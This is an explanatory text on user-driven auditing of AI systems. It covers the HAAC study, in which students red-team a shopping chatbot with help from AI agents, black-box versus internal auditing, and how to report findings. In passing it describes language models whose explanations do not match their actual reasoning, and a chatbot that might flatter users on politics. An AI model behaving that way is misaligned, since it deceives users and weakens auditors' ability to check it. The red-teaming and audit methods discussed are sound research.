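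Even a correct prediction shows only that a user and a classifier disagree. Some of the 17 participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought the word was never acceptable. No setting of the classifier would satisfy both groups. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that a majority vote can hide the biases an audit is supposed to find. In the invented table, Ben would lose such a vote on every comment, even if the comments were about a group he belonged to. Lam wants developers to see these disagreements and decide openly which views their system should follow. That is better than hiding the disagreements in an average, but the company still makes the decision.

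### WeAudit and help from other users

WeAudit is for auditing text-to-image systems, which generate pictures from written prompts. Its users get most of their help from one another. They can compare outputs side by side, study worked examples, see what others have tried and discuss their findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists six activities in the WeAudit workflow: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. Users can return to earlier activities as they learn more.

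The side-by-side comparison encourages users to choose prompts that differ in only one respect. Someone who asks for "a nurse at work" and sees four women may not find the result odd, but the contrast is hard to miss when changing "nurse" to "doctor" produces four men beside them. Users would still need to run both prompts repeatedly to see whether the pattern holds.

Discussion and verification address a weakness of the Twitter cropping tests, in which users had no good way to keep track of one another's results. In a study of WeAudit that lasted several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. AI practitioners thought they could act on the reports and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. This favourable summary comes from Park and colleagues, four of whom also worked on WeAudit. Because the WeAudit study assessed the system as a whole, it could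 not separate the effects of the examples, comparisons and discussion. The practitioners' interest is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of usefulness than a company correcting its model because of a report.

Worked examples can also direct users' attention, as the lesson on bias did for the teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' study. After seeing an example about race, a WeAudit user might miss impossible crochet stitches they would otherwise have noticed. Similarly, reading the first user's interpretation may lead someone to see the same thing in the pictures, so people verifying a finding should write down their own judgment before opening the discussion.

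### HAAC and its AI agents

HAAC, short for Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, keeps much of WeAudit's workflow but replaces the other users with AI agents. Park and colleagues tested it on a shopping chatbot that they built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to recommend products. The chatbot's possible failures included inventing a product's specifications, ignoring a stated budget, and saying with unjustified confidence that a charger would work with a laptop.

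| Task | What the AI agent does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a test | Suggests three messages, with a reason for each | Send, edit or ignore them |
| Read the reply | Nothing | Decide whether to continue |
| Judge the conversation | Flags a possible failure and gives its type and risk level | Confirm or dismiss the flag |
| Write the report | Drafts three or four sentences | Edit and submit the draft |
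| Combine the reports | Groups them by type of test, failure and product | Decide which findings matter |

In February 2026, 71 students on a university course used the system in class. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half started with the agents, so practice should not have favoured either version overall.

The 71 students were meant to resemble ordinary users, but 46 were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering. Most of the students had never done red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. The study is therefore better evidence about people new to auditing than about people without technical training.

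| Measure | Without agents | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful tests | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Auditors with at least one success | 9 of 71 | 32 of 71 |
| Types of test tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Tests rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

A success is a test that made the assistant fail. The first row averages the auditors' individual success rates so that the busiest auditors don't dominate the result. The third row is a count based on the published results for each auditor. Thirty auditors did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. Most auditors still found no failures in their 12 minutes with the agents.

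The agents broadened individual auditors' searches more than the group's. Even without the agents, the 71 auditors together tried every type of test and looked for every type of failure. With the agents, more people tried the rarer types of test. The agents also led people to run 25% more tests, which may account for much of the added variety. The average number of product categories each auditor tried rose by about the same proportion, from 2.5 to 3.1.

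### Did the agents find more failures?

The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% has three possible explanations. The suggested messages may have been better tests. The agent that flagged failures, which Park and colleagues call the Detector, may have helped auditors notice failures they would otherwise have missed. Or the Detector may have led auditors to count acceptable replies as failures, which would raise the figure without improving the audit.

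The study cannot fully separate these explanations because a test counted as successful if the auditor concluded that it was. Park and colleagues used another AI model to extract that conclusion from the auditor's notes and final report. Auditors submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without any edits, so what counted as the auditor's conclusion often came from text that an AI agent had written. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have changed how auditors interpreted the replies, and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

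Of the messages that auditors wrote themselves, 4.4% succeeded without the agents and 12.9% succeeded when the agents were available. The auditors may have learned from the suggestions they saw. One said that writing prompts became much easier after "I got the hang of it". But the Detector's verdicts could also have raised the figure. If the suggestions taught people to write better tests, auditors who used the agents first should have done better in their later session without them. Comparing the two session orders would be a simple way to check.

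More generous labelling could explain the whole rise only if it were very common. If the true success rate with the agents had stayed at 4.4%, the 310 tests would have produced about 14 successes, so about 37 of the 51 reported successes would have to be mistakes. That is possible, since one auditor complained that the Detector "wanted to over report", but it seems more likely that the agents also helped auditors find some real failures. Experts could get a firmer answer by relabelling all 558 tests, which would be fairly easy because the version the students used handled mainly single messages.

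The suggested messages succeeded in 19.1% of tests, compared with 12.9% for the messages that auditors wrote while they had the agents. There were so few successes that this difference could easily have arisen by chance, so it is weak evidence that the AI wrote better tests than the people did.

### How much judgment the auditors kept

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests. In 96% of those 275, the failure type the auditor entered matched the Detector's, and in 81% the auditor's severity rating matched its risk level. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 16.5% success rate. They seem to show that auditors accepted nearly all of the Detector's output, but if auditors had agreed that all 275 were failures, the success rate would have been 89%.

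Park and colleagues don't explain the gap. Auditors may often have used the labels to describe the failure they were trying to provoke, even when the assistant had replied well. The severity ratings fit this explanation. Auditors rated 133 assisted tests high or critical, though only 51 succeeded. Without the agents, they rated 35 tests high or critical, though only 11 succeeded. The 96% therefore does not mean that people confirmed 264 failures.

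HAAC's auditors saw the Detector's answer before submitting their own, so the match doesn't measure coder agreement either. We can't tell from a match whether an auditor thought carefully and reached the same conclusion or simply left the Detector's label in place.

The unedited reports are clearer evidence of reliance. Auditors changed only 10 of 160 drafts. Careful auditors would probably have changed more, if only to add what they had noticed themselves, although some drafts may not have needed editing because they were only three or four sentences about a short conversation. One auditor felt "more related to" the reports they had written without AI and said that with it they "didn't spend much time actually thinking". The assisted reports were about three times as long, but the agent wrote most of the extra words, so length is weak evidence of how much the auditor had observed.

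Auditors were more selective about the suggested tests:

- 33 used only suggested messages.
- 21 used none.
- 17 combined suggestions with their own.

In the survey afterwards, 24 people said the suggestions had helped them think of tests they might not have imagined, while 10 thought their own were more creative or effective. Six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. One of them said that, after using a few, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style".

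The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the shopping assistant on Gemini 2.5. Because these models are closely related, the Detector may fail to flag some of the dangerous advice that the assistant gives. A person who reads the reply carefully, instead of waiting for a flag, can still notice the danger and report it.

### What practitioners need from an audit record

Park and colleagues then showed the students' records to four practitioners who evaluate or oversee AI systems. All four worked at or with the same online marketplace, so other companies may have different needs. The practitioners used a dashboard that grouped the tests and let them open the conversations behind each total. It included unsuccessful tests and kept both judgments when an auditor and the Detector disagreed.

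Their requests went well beyond a list of failures. The table combines them with Park and colleagues' recommendations.

| What practitioners want to know | What the record should include |
| --- | --- |
| How thoroughly did people test? | Every attempt, with success rates for each category |
| Who took part? | Relevant information about the auditors |
| How did this finding come about? | The whole conversation, the reason for calling it a failure, and which parts an AI agent wrote |
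| Did the repair work? | The exact messages in order, so that someone can run them again |
| Are the auditing agents reliable? | Their versions, when their methods were last updated, and why they suggested each test |

The practitioners disagreed about which failures to investigate first. One started with the most common type, and another put severity ahead of frequency. A third would escalate problems with privacy, fairness or company policy no matter how rare they were. A single ranking could therefore hide the findings one of them most needed. The record should keep frequency and severity separate so readers can sort the results themselves.

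They were also concerned about the agents. One said her job had become "to manage the red teaming agents" rather than to attack AI systems. Another feared that generated tests would "converge upon averages" and cover a narrower range of behaviour. Some warned that adding an agent could be the first step towards replacing human auditors to save money.

They ask for version information because a change in the number of failures can have several causes. If auditors provoke 50 failures in March and only 20 in June, the company may have improved its assistant, the Detector may have changed, or the suggested tests may have become dated. If Mara and Joel used an AI agent to suggest photos or label the results, their log would need to include the agent's version as well as the app's.

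### Letting the auditor judge first

IndieLabel's users rate comments before the software looks for places where the classifier's output conflicts with their judgment, whereas HAAC's auditors see the Detector's verdict before deciding whether to accept it. IndieLabel's order is better for learning what users think, even though the software goes on to predict thousands of ratings they never gave.

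Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that does part of the thinking for them. Their results suggest using AI more freely for the first kind. A weak suggestion for a test does little harm, because the auditor can ignore it or discover that it doesn't work, but a wrong verdict from the AI can be recorded as a human judgment and mislead later readers.

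HAAC could let auditors form their own judgments first and still keep most of its speed. Auditors could spend the first few minutes on their own ideas before seeing any suggestions. After each reply, they could record whether the assistant had failed and how seriously, and only then see the Detector's answer. The system would save both judgments and any later change of mind. It could still draft the report, but the auditor would write the sentence explaining why the reply was a problem.

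A new study could then test the agents separately by giving one group only suggested tests, another only the Detector, a third both and a fourth neither. Judges who did not know which group each reply came from would assess all the replies. If the suggestions raised the number of failures the judges confirmed, they would have improved the tests. If the Detector raised only the number of failures auditors reported, it would mainly have changed how auditors labeled replies.

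## Which conclusions the six cases can bear

In the HAAC study, it was hard to tell how much of each finding came from the students and how much from the AI agents. The same question applies to users and researchers in the other cases. The table shows who did what in each case and the strongest claim the case supports. The feed case has two rows because people tested YouTube and Instagram in very different ways. IndieLabel represents the guided tools.

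| Case | Who chose the hypothesis | Who chose the inputs | Who labelled the outputs | Control | Repeat runs | Strongest claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok filters | A researcher, from the teenagers' ideas | Teenagers chose the jobs, researchers the faces | Teenagers, then researchers | Same faces and settings for every job | None | Causal: the job word changed how these faces looked |
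| Twitter cropping | Users | Users | No labels needed | Swapped positions and ties | Unnecessary, since a picture always got the same crop | Existence: the crop kept one particular face wherever it stood |
| LinkedIn reach | Users | Users | No labels needed | Same text in one test, none in most others | None | Existence: the same text got very unequal reach from four accounts |
| Instacart prices | Organisers | Organisers | No labels needed | Same store, products and time | Five groups, each tested once | Existence, and frequency for the chosen products |
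| YouTube buttons | Mozilla | Volunteers, by rejecting videos | Research assistants | A button that sent nothing, assigned at random | Thousands of volunteers | Causal: the buttons reduced similar recommendations |
| Instagram Teen Accounts | Organisers | Young testers | Young testers | One account with general interests | None | Existence: Instagram recommended sexual posts to accounts registered to teenagers |
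| IndieLabel | Users | Users chose topics, researchers the comments | Users, with software predicting most ratings | None | 17 people worked separately | Existence: a user and the classifier disagreed about a comment |

Both causal claims come from projects in which researchers set up the comparison. The users who worked alone, on Twitter and LinkedIn, produced evidence that supports only existence claims. A later study by Twitter's own employees supports a difference claim.

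Ordinary users may be able to do better, because most of what the researchers added to the filter audit was organisation, such as the shared faces and spreadsheet. Twitter's users had no such organisation, and Li and colleagues point out that people in a user-driven audit may not share a goal, or even have an explicit one.

Some of the help was closer to teaching. When Twyla was describing the changes in each picture in words, a facilitator suggested that she count them. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, she kept her descriptions and added a score from 0 to 100 for how masculine or feminine each face looked. Another person would have struggled to reproduce those scores. The audit's most reliable percentages come from the researchers' own labels.

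Expert involvement doesn't guarantee rigour either. Twitter's first bias test was too small, and the organisers of the Instacart test, not the volunteers, produced the shaky figure of $1,200 a year. The LinkedIn trial described earlier would need 200 patient women, a public list and a coin to toss. Its organisers would probably want advice only on the number of participants, which is hard to guess.

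### Existence claims and clean results

An existence claim, which says that a system has behaved a certain way at least once, needs one input-output pair, recorded with its date, version and settings, and some reason to trust the record. Each of the six cases has at least one such pair. A screenshot is enough to show a price, but when the claim depends on judgement, such as whether a post is sexual, readers need to see the output and judge for themselves.

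It takes much more to show that a problem is absent. Suppose Mara and Joel run photo B through their Dusk filter 30 times, and it never lightens the skin. They can work out which rates of lightening this result makes unlikely:

1. If Dusk lightened the skin in 10% of runs, each run would have a 90% chance of leaving it alone.
2. The chance of 30 such runs in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%.
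3. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21%.

A rate above 10% would therefore be unlikely to produce this result, but a rate of 5% would give 30 clean runs about one time in five. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the highest plausible rate, here 3/30, or 10%. To lower that to 1%, the friends would need 300 clean runs. The runs also have to be independent, so thirty people who uploaded the same picture to Twitter had in effect run one test.

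Even 300 runs without a failure would support conclusions only about photo B at those settings. Ziyi found that TikTok's model did nothing to upside-down faces, which no number of tests on upright faces would have revealed. Most students in the HAAC study could truthfully have reported that they found nothing wrong, but their classmates did find failures, so a shopper would have been unwise to feel reassured by those reports.

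Researchers call this kind of testing black-box because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the tester makes further assumptions. Testers usually assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones, but people who look for unusual failures have good reason to doubt this.

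### Frequency claims

A frequency claim needs a defined set of uses, a fair sample from that set, and labels that other people would also give. It should include a margin of error. For example, the researchers' figure of 96% for rappers means that 46 of 48 pictures looked male. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well.

The simplest textbook formula gives a range of about 90% to 101% here, but a share can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval works better for shares near 0% or 100%. Its constants all come from 1.96, the standard multiplier for 95% intervals.

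1. Add 1.92 to the 46 male-looking pictures and 3.84 to the total of 48. Then 47.92/51.84 gives 92.4%, the middle of the interval.
2. Multiply the 46 by the 2 exceptions and divide by 48, which gives 1.917. Add 0.96 and take the square root, which gives about 1.70.
3. Multiply by 1.96 and divide by 51.84, which gives 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.
4. The interval runs from 6.4 points below the middle to 6.4 points above it, or roughly 86% to 99%.

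This treats the 48 pictures as independent, but they came from only 12 faces, each used with four prompts. A face that comes out male as a "happy rapper" will probably come out male as a "tired rapper" too. If the four pictures of each face showed the same gender, the group would have only 12 independent results, and the same calculation would give an interval from about 70% to nearly 100%. The right interval is between these two in width. Neither accounts for researchers having picked the faces, many of them celebrities, instead of drawing them at random from TikTok's users.

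The 96% is also easier to interpret with a baseline. Half the original faces were male, so a filter that changed nobody's gender would have scored about 50%. The number of female faces that the filter made look male describes its effect better than the 96% does. That number must be at least 22 of 24, even if all 24 pictures made from male faces still looked male.

The confidence intervals don't account for disagreement about how to label the pictures. Two of the teenagers reported that every judge looked female. The researchers evidently counted fewer, since judges aren't among the occupations with their highest shares of female-looking pictures, which range from 83% for receptionists to 75% for fast food workers and nail technicians. The level of agreement among the researchers is also uncertain. Their average kappa of 0.65 has a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.72, which starts slightly below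 the conventional cut-off for "substantial" agreement.

Inputs chosen to provoke a failure can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Suppose 2% of a shopping assistant's customers ask whether a charger fits their laptop, and the assistant gets 20% of those answers wrong but only 0.5% of its other answers. In 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would give 40 wrong answers about chargers and 49 about everything else, an overall failure rate of about 0.9%. An auditor who suspects the charger answers might send 100 messages, half of them about chargers, and find about 10 failures. That 10% rate accurately describes the auditor's messages, but it is more than ten times the rate customers experience. To convert one rate into the other, the auditor would need to know how often customers ask about chargers, and usually only the company knows that.

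The same problem affects the success rates in the HAAC study and the 54% in Twitter's measurement. Mozilla came closest to measuring ordinary use, although its volunteers may not have been typical users.

The number of complaints doesn't reliably measure how often people encounter harm. In the diary study by DeVos and colleagues, participants received $5 per report, up to $30, and the 22 people who sent any reports averaged just over seven, so some continued after reaching the payment limit. Still, the total of 160 reports reflects the payment and the instructions as well as how often participants came across something harmful.

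### Difference claims

To claim that results differ between two groups, an auditor has to test both groups the same way, use enough independent cases, and know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Mosnar and colleagues measured that variation with pairs of identical TikTok accounts. The filter audit meets the first condition well, so its contrast between receptionists and rappers is convincing even without repeat runs. The Instacart researchers also treated their shoppers alike, but could rule out only fairly large differences between kinds of shopper.

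An audit that makes many comparisons will find some differences by luck. Comparing 25 occupations on three traits (gender, race and age) takes 75 comparisons. A difference is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If occupation had no effect on any of the traits, about 4 of the 75 comparisons would still look significant (75 × 0.05 = 3.75). If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%.

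The race results from the filter audit show how this could mislead someone. The researchers saw a change of race in 13% of all pictures, and list rappers, carpenters and senators as the occupations where it happened most:

1. For rappers the figure was 60%, or 29 of 48 pictures. Leaving them out, the average for the other 24 occupations was about 11%.
2. For carpenters and senators it was 19% each, or 9 of 48 pictures, when an average occupation would have had about 5.
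3. If the true rate were 11% for all 24 occupations, each would have about an 8% chance of reaching 9 pictures or more by luck.
4. Across 24 occupations, that makes about two lucky ones, which is exactly how many there were.

The results for carpenters and senators therefore give no good reason to think that those jobs change people's race more than others do. At the low end, the gap between astronauts at 6% and lawyers at 8% amounts to a single picture. The result for rappers is far too large to explain this way.

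An auditor can guard against false alarms by naming a few comparisons before testing, or by treating a surprising difference as a new hypothesis and checking it on fresh inputs. The auditor can also use a stricter threshold. For 75 comparisons, dividing 5% by 75 gives about 0.07%, and a difference that passes at that level is unlikely to be due to chance. Lay auditors seldom do any of this, and much of the problem arises before they calculate anything. A person who looks through 25 occupations and reports the most dramatic one has made 25 comparisons, even if the report mentions only one.

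### Causal claims

An auditor can show that a feature of the input caused a difference in the output only by changing that feature alone or assigning it at random. The teenagers changed the job word and kept the faces and settings the same, while Mozilla assigned the signals at random. Both produced good evidence, although neither the teenagers nor Mozilla's volunteers could see inside the systems they tested. Most of the LinkedIn tests changed too much at once or had no comparison account.

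Claims about a rule inside the system are much harder to support. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why outputs can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning that the test doesn't detect. Consumer products also combine several parts that an outsider can't test separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. Ishmael and Ziyi had this problem with their classmates' filter.

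People who test chatbots often ask the chatbot why it gave an answer. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. An auditor should record such an explanation as one more output, not as evidence of the cause.

### Harm, intent and breach of law

A well-supported claim about what a system does may still not show whether it hurt anyone. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that harm depends on how people experience and interpret an output, as well as on what it contains. Two people from the same demographic group can have good reasons for reading the same reply differently. Cha focuses on cases less obvious than slurs, explicit stereotypes and open abuse, which most people agree are harmful.

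Cha gives the example of a user who at first enjoys food recommendations from their own culture but later finds them reductive. A repeat run would show the same output, even though the user now experiences it as harmful. To detect that change, the auditor would have to ask the user about their experience more than once.

In the Instagram test, the young adults' daily ratings are fair evidence that the feeds upset some of them, but weaker evidence about 15-year-olds, who may be more or less easily upset by the same videos. The Instacart volunteers couldn't show that shoppers as a whole had lost money, because they didn't know the earlier prices.

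Intent is even harder to establish, because different intentions can produce the same output. Participants in DeVos and colleagues' study disagreed about who was responsible for the Google image results they saw. Four thought Google had produced the representation on purpose, six thought the algorithm was neutral and reflected its data, and eight thought it was targeting them individually. Some may have held more than one of these views, and the images were compatible with all three.

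Evidence of intent usually comes from documents and people. A page advertising price tests to retailers showed plainly that someone had planned an experiment with egg prices, which the price differences alone could not show. Internal messages or testimony could do the same in other cases. Without such evidence, a lay auditor can report that a filter lightened dark skin but has no basis for saying that the company intended it.

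Screenshots alone may not prove that a company broke the law, because legal rules often include conditions that no screenshot can show. New York's pricing act applies only when a company uses personal data, so proof that two people saw different prices doesn't prove a breach. Settling the question about the saltines' "original" prices would require the store's past prices.

A public promise without such conditions, like Instacart's promise of equal item prices, is easier to test, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether breaking it was illegal. Evidence from lay users has mostly served to start inquiries, in which officials can demand records that users lack.

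### What experience leads users to find and miss

DeVos (who now publishes as DeVrio) and colleagues give the most detailed account of how ordinary users decide where to look. They first asked 23 people to search Google for images of five subjects: a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The researchers chose these subjects because they expected biased results. The participants then made up their own searches, kept the two-week diary, and met in four small workshops to discuss some of the reports.

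Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on things they had lived through, heard about or seen in the media. One, who described themselves as plus-size, noticed that pictures of a "group of people" didn't show a range of body sizes. Another searched for pictures of a maid because they remembered the film *The Help*. When judging the wedding pictures, many participants pointed out that there were no disabled people, which the researchers had not anticipated.

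According to one diary report, searching for a "person with disability" mostly brought up wheelchairs and canes. A workshop participant whose family had looked up symptoms while a child was being diagnosed with autism saw at once that these results could mislead someone searching for the same reason. An expert without that experience might have counted the wheelchairs without considering how the results could affect parents.

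Experience can also make a problem harder to see. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. A third saw no harm in the women wearing makeup, and traced this view to their mother. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Google may have shown the participants different pictures. The study also relies on people's own accounts of why they searched as they did.

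Some participants searched for a term because they expected biased results, found little or no evidence of bias, and still concluded that they had been right. They also sometimes took one or two pictures of a particular kind of person as evidence that a group was fairly represented, and sometimes as evidence that it wasn't. Writing down a hypothesis beforehand, along with the result that would refute it, would have helped with both problems.

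Who takes part limits what a group can find. DeVos and colleagues recruited about twice as many women as men, although they invited every man who filled in their form, and no volunteer described themselves as very conservative. Problems that men or very conservative people would have noticed are probably underrepresented in the 160 reports. The researchers acknowledge that the five opening searches may also have steered everyone towards stereotypes in pictures.

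DeVos and colleagues suggest giving people auditing tasks that match their experience, while keeping the whole group varied. That makes sense for finding problems. For measuring them, it would be better to include output labels from people who have no particular reason to expect the bias, and to report both groups' answers.

Users can also test only the systems they can access. In child welfare or criminal justice, officials operate the software, and the families and defendants it affects may never see an output or know that the software exists, in which case their lived experience can't help them test it.

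### The dispute over testing from outside

Supporters of lay audits value this local knowledge because experts may have no substitute for it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on designing auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, describes earlier work in which communities found culturally specific harms that standard evaluations had missed. Cha adds that researchers usually test a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, while many people use one that has adapted to them over months. Researchers may therefore be testing behaviour those people never see.

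Cha supports user audits but has two concerns about them. Most end in recommendations to developers, so the people who do the work may not be the ones who benefit. Asking members of minority groups to keep explaining what harms them also takes up their time and intrudes on their privacy.

Critics of outside testing think it is too weak for judging whether an AI system is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls audits based only on outputs insufficient for rigorous safety assessment, and cites research suggesting they detect too few risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe assessments that rely on public information and products as "valuable but insufficient". For the most capable models, they want independent experts to interview staff and examine the model's internals, its training and how the company makes safety decisions.

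Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, meaning justified confidence in an auditor's conclusions, and say the top two are not yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

The two sides are mostly making different claims. Supporters of lay audits say that users find harms nobody had looked for, and a few good examples can prove that. Assurance is close to a claim that harms are absent, so an auditor who provides it has to consider inputs that no one has tried, models that a company uses only internally, and whether someone could steal the model. The teenagers' 1,200 tests don't help answer those questions, though full access to TikTok's model would not have led anyone to ask about nail technicians.

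They also use the word "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) says that audits cover a system's outcomes, while assurance also covers the processes behind them. Brundage and colleagues include access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit. None of the six cases would meet that definition, but all of them fit the broader one that researchers of consumer systems use.

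Black-box methods can support claims about differences and causes, although this is still disputed. Mozilla measured the effect of YouTube's buttons without seeing inside YouTube, and a random sample of ordinary uses can give a good estimate of how often something happens. Casper and colleagues write that black-box methods can only show that failures exist. They are right that these methods can't guarantee the absence of failures, but their claim is too strong as a general statement.

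Their objection is stronger where the claim is about a system's reasoning. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter people by agreeing with their politics. An outsider can only try many conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to the model could check whether its internal state represents the user as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence that the chatbot won't adjust its answers to the user's politics. A similar check at LinkedIn could show whether the ranking model detects an author's gender from the text it receives. It couldn't show whether readers react differently to women, and access to the model didn't establish the cause of the racial gap at Twitter either.

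*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor needs, because this access provides concrete evidence about the actual system, and asks when an auditor should have more. That is a sensible starting point, but the paper overstates the results when it describes them as guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is roughly true for a filter at fixed settings, whereas a feed or a chatbot with a memory may treat a test account quite differently from a real user.

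Both sides have reason to say how long their findings can be relied on. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of an assessment, and want assessors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. Mosnar and colleagues found that several conclusions about TikTok no longer held after about three years. Mara and Joel record some of these conditions in the date, version and settings columns of their log.

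The dispute also matters to companies, which may prefer testing that keeps outsiders away from their code. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated. The Instacart case gives good reason to doubt it, because no one could tell from the prices alone how the company had decided who saw which price.

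## Reporting a finding, having it checked, and the rules on testing

Mara and Joel's log records every run of the Dusk filter, but a stranger also needs to know what they conclude from it and how to repeat the test. Suppose they have now finished a larger one. Forty friends with light skin each let them use a portrait. Mara and Joel made a copy of each with darker skin, ran all 80 pictures through Dusk once, and measured the brightness of a marked spot on the cheek. The results are again invented. Their report has five parts:

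| Part | What Mara and Joel write |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | In version 4.2 at strength 50, Dusk lightened the skin in 31 of 40 portraits with digitally darkened skin, and in 6 of the 40 originals. |
| Conditions | 14–16 March, one phone (model given), one account, all other effects off |
| Full log | All 80 runs and two crashes, with the input and output files |
| Instructions | Load the original file, apply Dusk, save at full size and measure the marked spot. "Lighter" means a rise of at least 5 points on a 100-point scale. |
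| Not tested | Unedited photos of people with dark skin, other strengths, other phones, video, variation between runs |

Other people will copy the claim without the rest of the report, so it has to be accurate on its own. Mara's first draft was "Dusk is racist and whitens dark skin every time." "Every time" is false, because nine of the darkened copies did not come out lighter. "Dark skin" suggests they tested pictures of people with dark skin, but they tested edited pictures of people with light skin. "Racist" could describe the filter's effect or its makers' intentions, and the test provides no evidence about intentions. The sentence in the table avoids these problems. If it is too long for a headline, "Dusk lightened most of the portraits we darkened" is also accurate.

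The log has to include the runs in which nothing happened. If Mara and Joel left out the nine unchanged copies, their result would change from 31 of 40 to 31 of 31. They can leave crashes out of the count, but they should tell readers how many they left out and why, as the Instacart researchers did when they explained which baskets they had rejected.

Companies may need more than this. Deng and colleagues worked with practitioners on a template for user audit reports that also covers who the auditors were, whom the problem might harm, how severe it is and why the auditors think so. Mara and Joel should keep their judgements about harm and severity separate from their measurements.

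A report about a chatbot may need to include more than the version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms it examined ask only for the model's name, so the tester has to add the rest.

### Having someone else check it

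A friend who remeasures the same 80 outputs can catch measuring mistakes, but cannot show that Dusk would produce similar outputs tomorrow. To test that, the friend would have to run the same pictures through Dusk again, preferably on another phone and account. Someone would need to try portraits of other people to find out whether the result extends beyond these 40.

Whoever repeats the test should work from the written instructions alone. If they have to call Joel to ask how he saved the pictures, the instructions are incomplete. They should also get the original files, because a messaging app may compress a photo and change its colours.

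If the repeat fails, the original result may have been a fluke, the checker may have done something differently, or the company may have changed the app. Longpre and colleagues note that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. So it is best to arrange the check before telling the company or posting the finding, and to keep screen recordings of the original runs.

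### What companies do with users' findings

Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners. Nine had run individual user studies, and eight had held focus groups. Nine of the 12 had hired crowdworkers or collected feedback inside the product to reach more people.

Practitioners struggled to find the right users. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers, which made it hard to reach communities their teams didn't already know. One, at an American company with few Asian employees, could not find enough Japanese and Korean users to judge labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree about its name. Another team tried to list the relevant combinations of identities but was overwhelmed by what a member called "a billion different categories".

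All 12 paid their testers. Setting the pay is simple when the company assigns a fixed task, but several practitioners did not know how much to pay people for exploring freely or discussing one another's ideas. One company also awarded stars for good feedback and kept a leaderboard.

Some findings changed products or plans. Conversations with donors from marginalised communities led one team to rethink the data behind a model it was building to predict who would donate to an institution. Another team paid crowdworkers to flag offensive sentences, and they caught many that its language models had missed. Five practitioners also used quotations from users to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing. One said that users' bad experiences moved business owners more than graphs did.

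The practitioners gave several reasons why other findings went unused:

- Managers wanted numbers. One practitioner who offered "a complex story" instead of a percentage was told by a product manager that this was "distracting and counterproductive".
- Written explanations take a long time to read, and a team that receives thousands has no quick way to pick out the important ones.
- Companies listen to some people more than others. Eight practitioners raised this, and one said that "it's all about [the] yelling power of the users". A complaint from a famous research institute would come before one from a community college student.
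- Teams with little data about a community could not get the money to study it, and so never got the data.
- Six feared bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it.

These interviews show obstacles to acting on a sound report, but not how often companies ignore one. All 12 practitioners were based in the United States, and most worked for large companies. All cared enough about the problem to have worked on it, three of them outside their official duties, so a company without such people may well do less.

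A lay tester can reduce the first two obstacles by putting a count and a short explanation at the top of the report. The third is harder to overcome alone, which is a good reason to report as a group or through an organisation.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it if the company has not fixed it by an agreed date. Delaying publication makes sense when publicity would help someone exploit the flaw, for example if adults could use it to contact children. Mara and Joel have less reason to wait, because nobody can do much damage by knowing that Dusk lightens skin.

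### Other places to send a finding

| Destination | What it can do | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Fix the product and check its own records | It may not reply, and it controls what the public learns |
| A regulator | Demand records and impose penalties | The problem has to fall under a law it enforces |
| A consumer organisation | Repeat the test with more people and campaign | It can take on only a few cases |
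| A journalist | Press the company for a public answer | The most striking example may replace the typical one |
| An incident database | Keep a record that others can search | It cannot make the company act |

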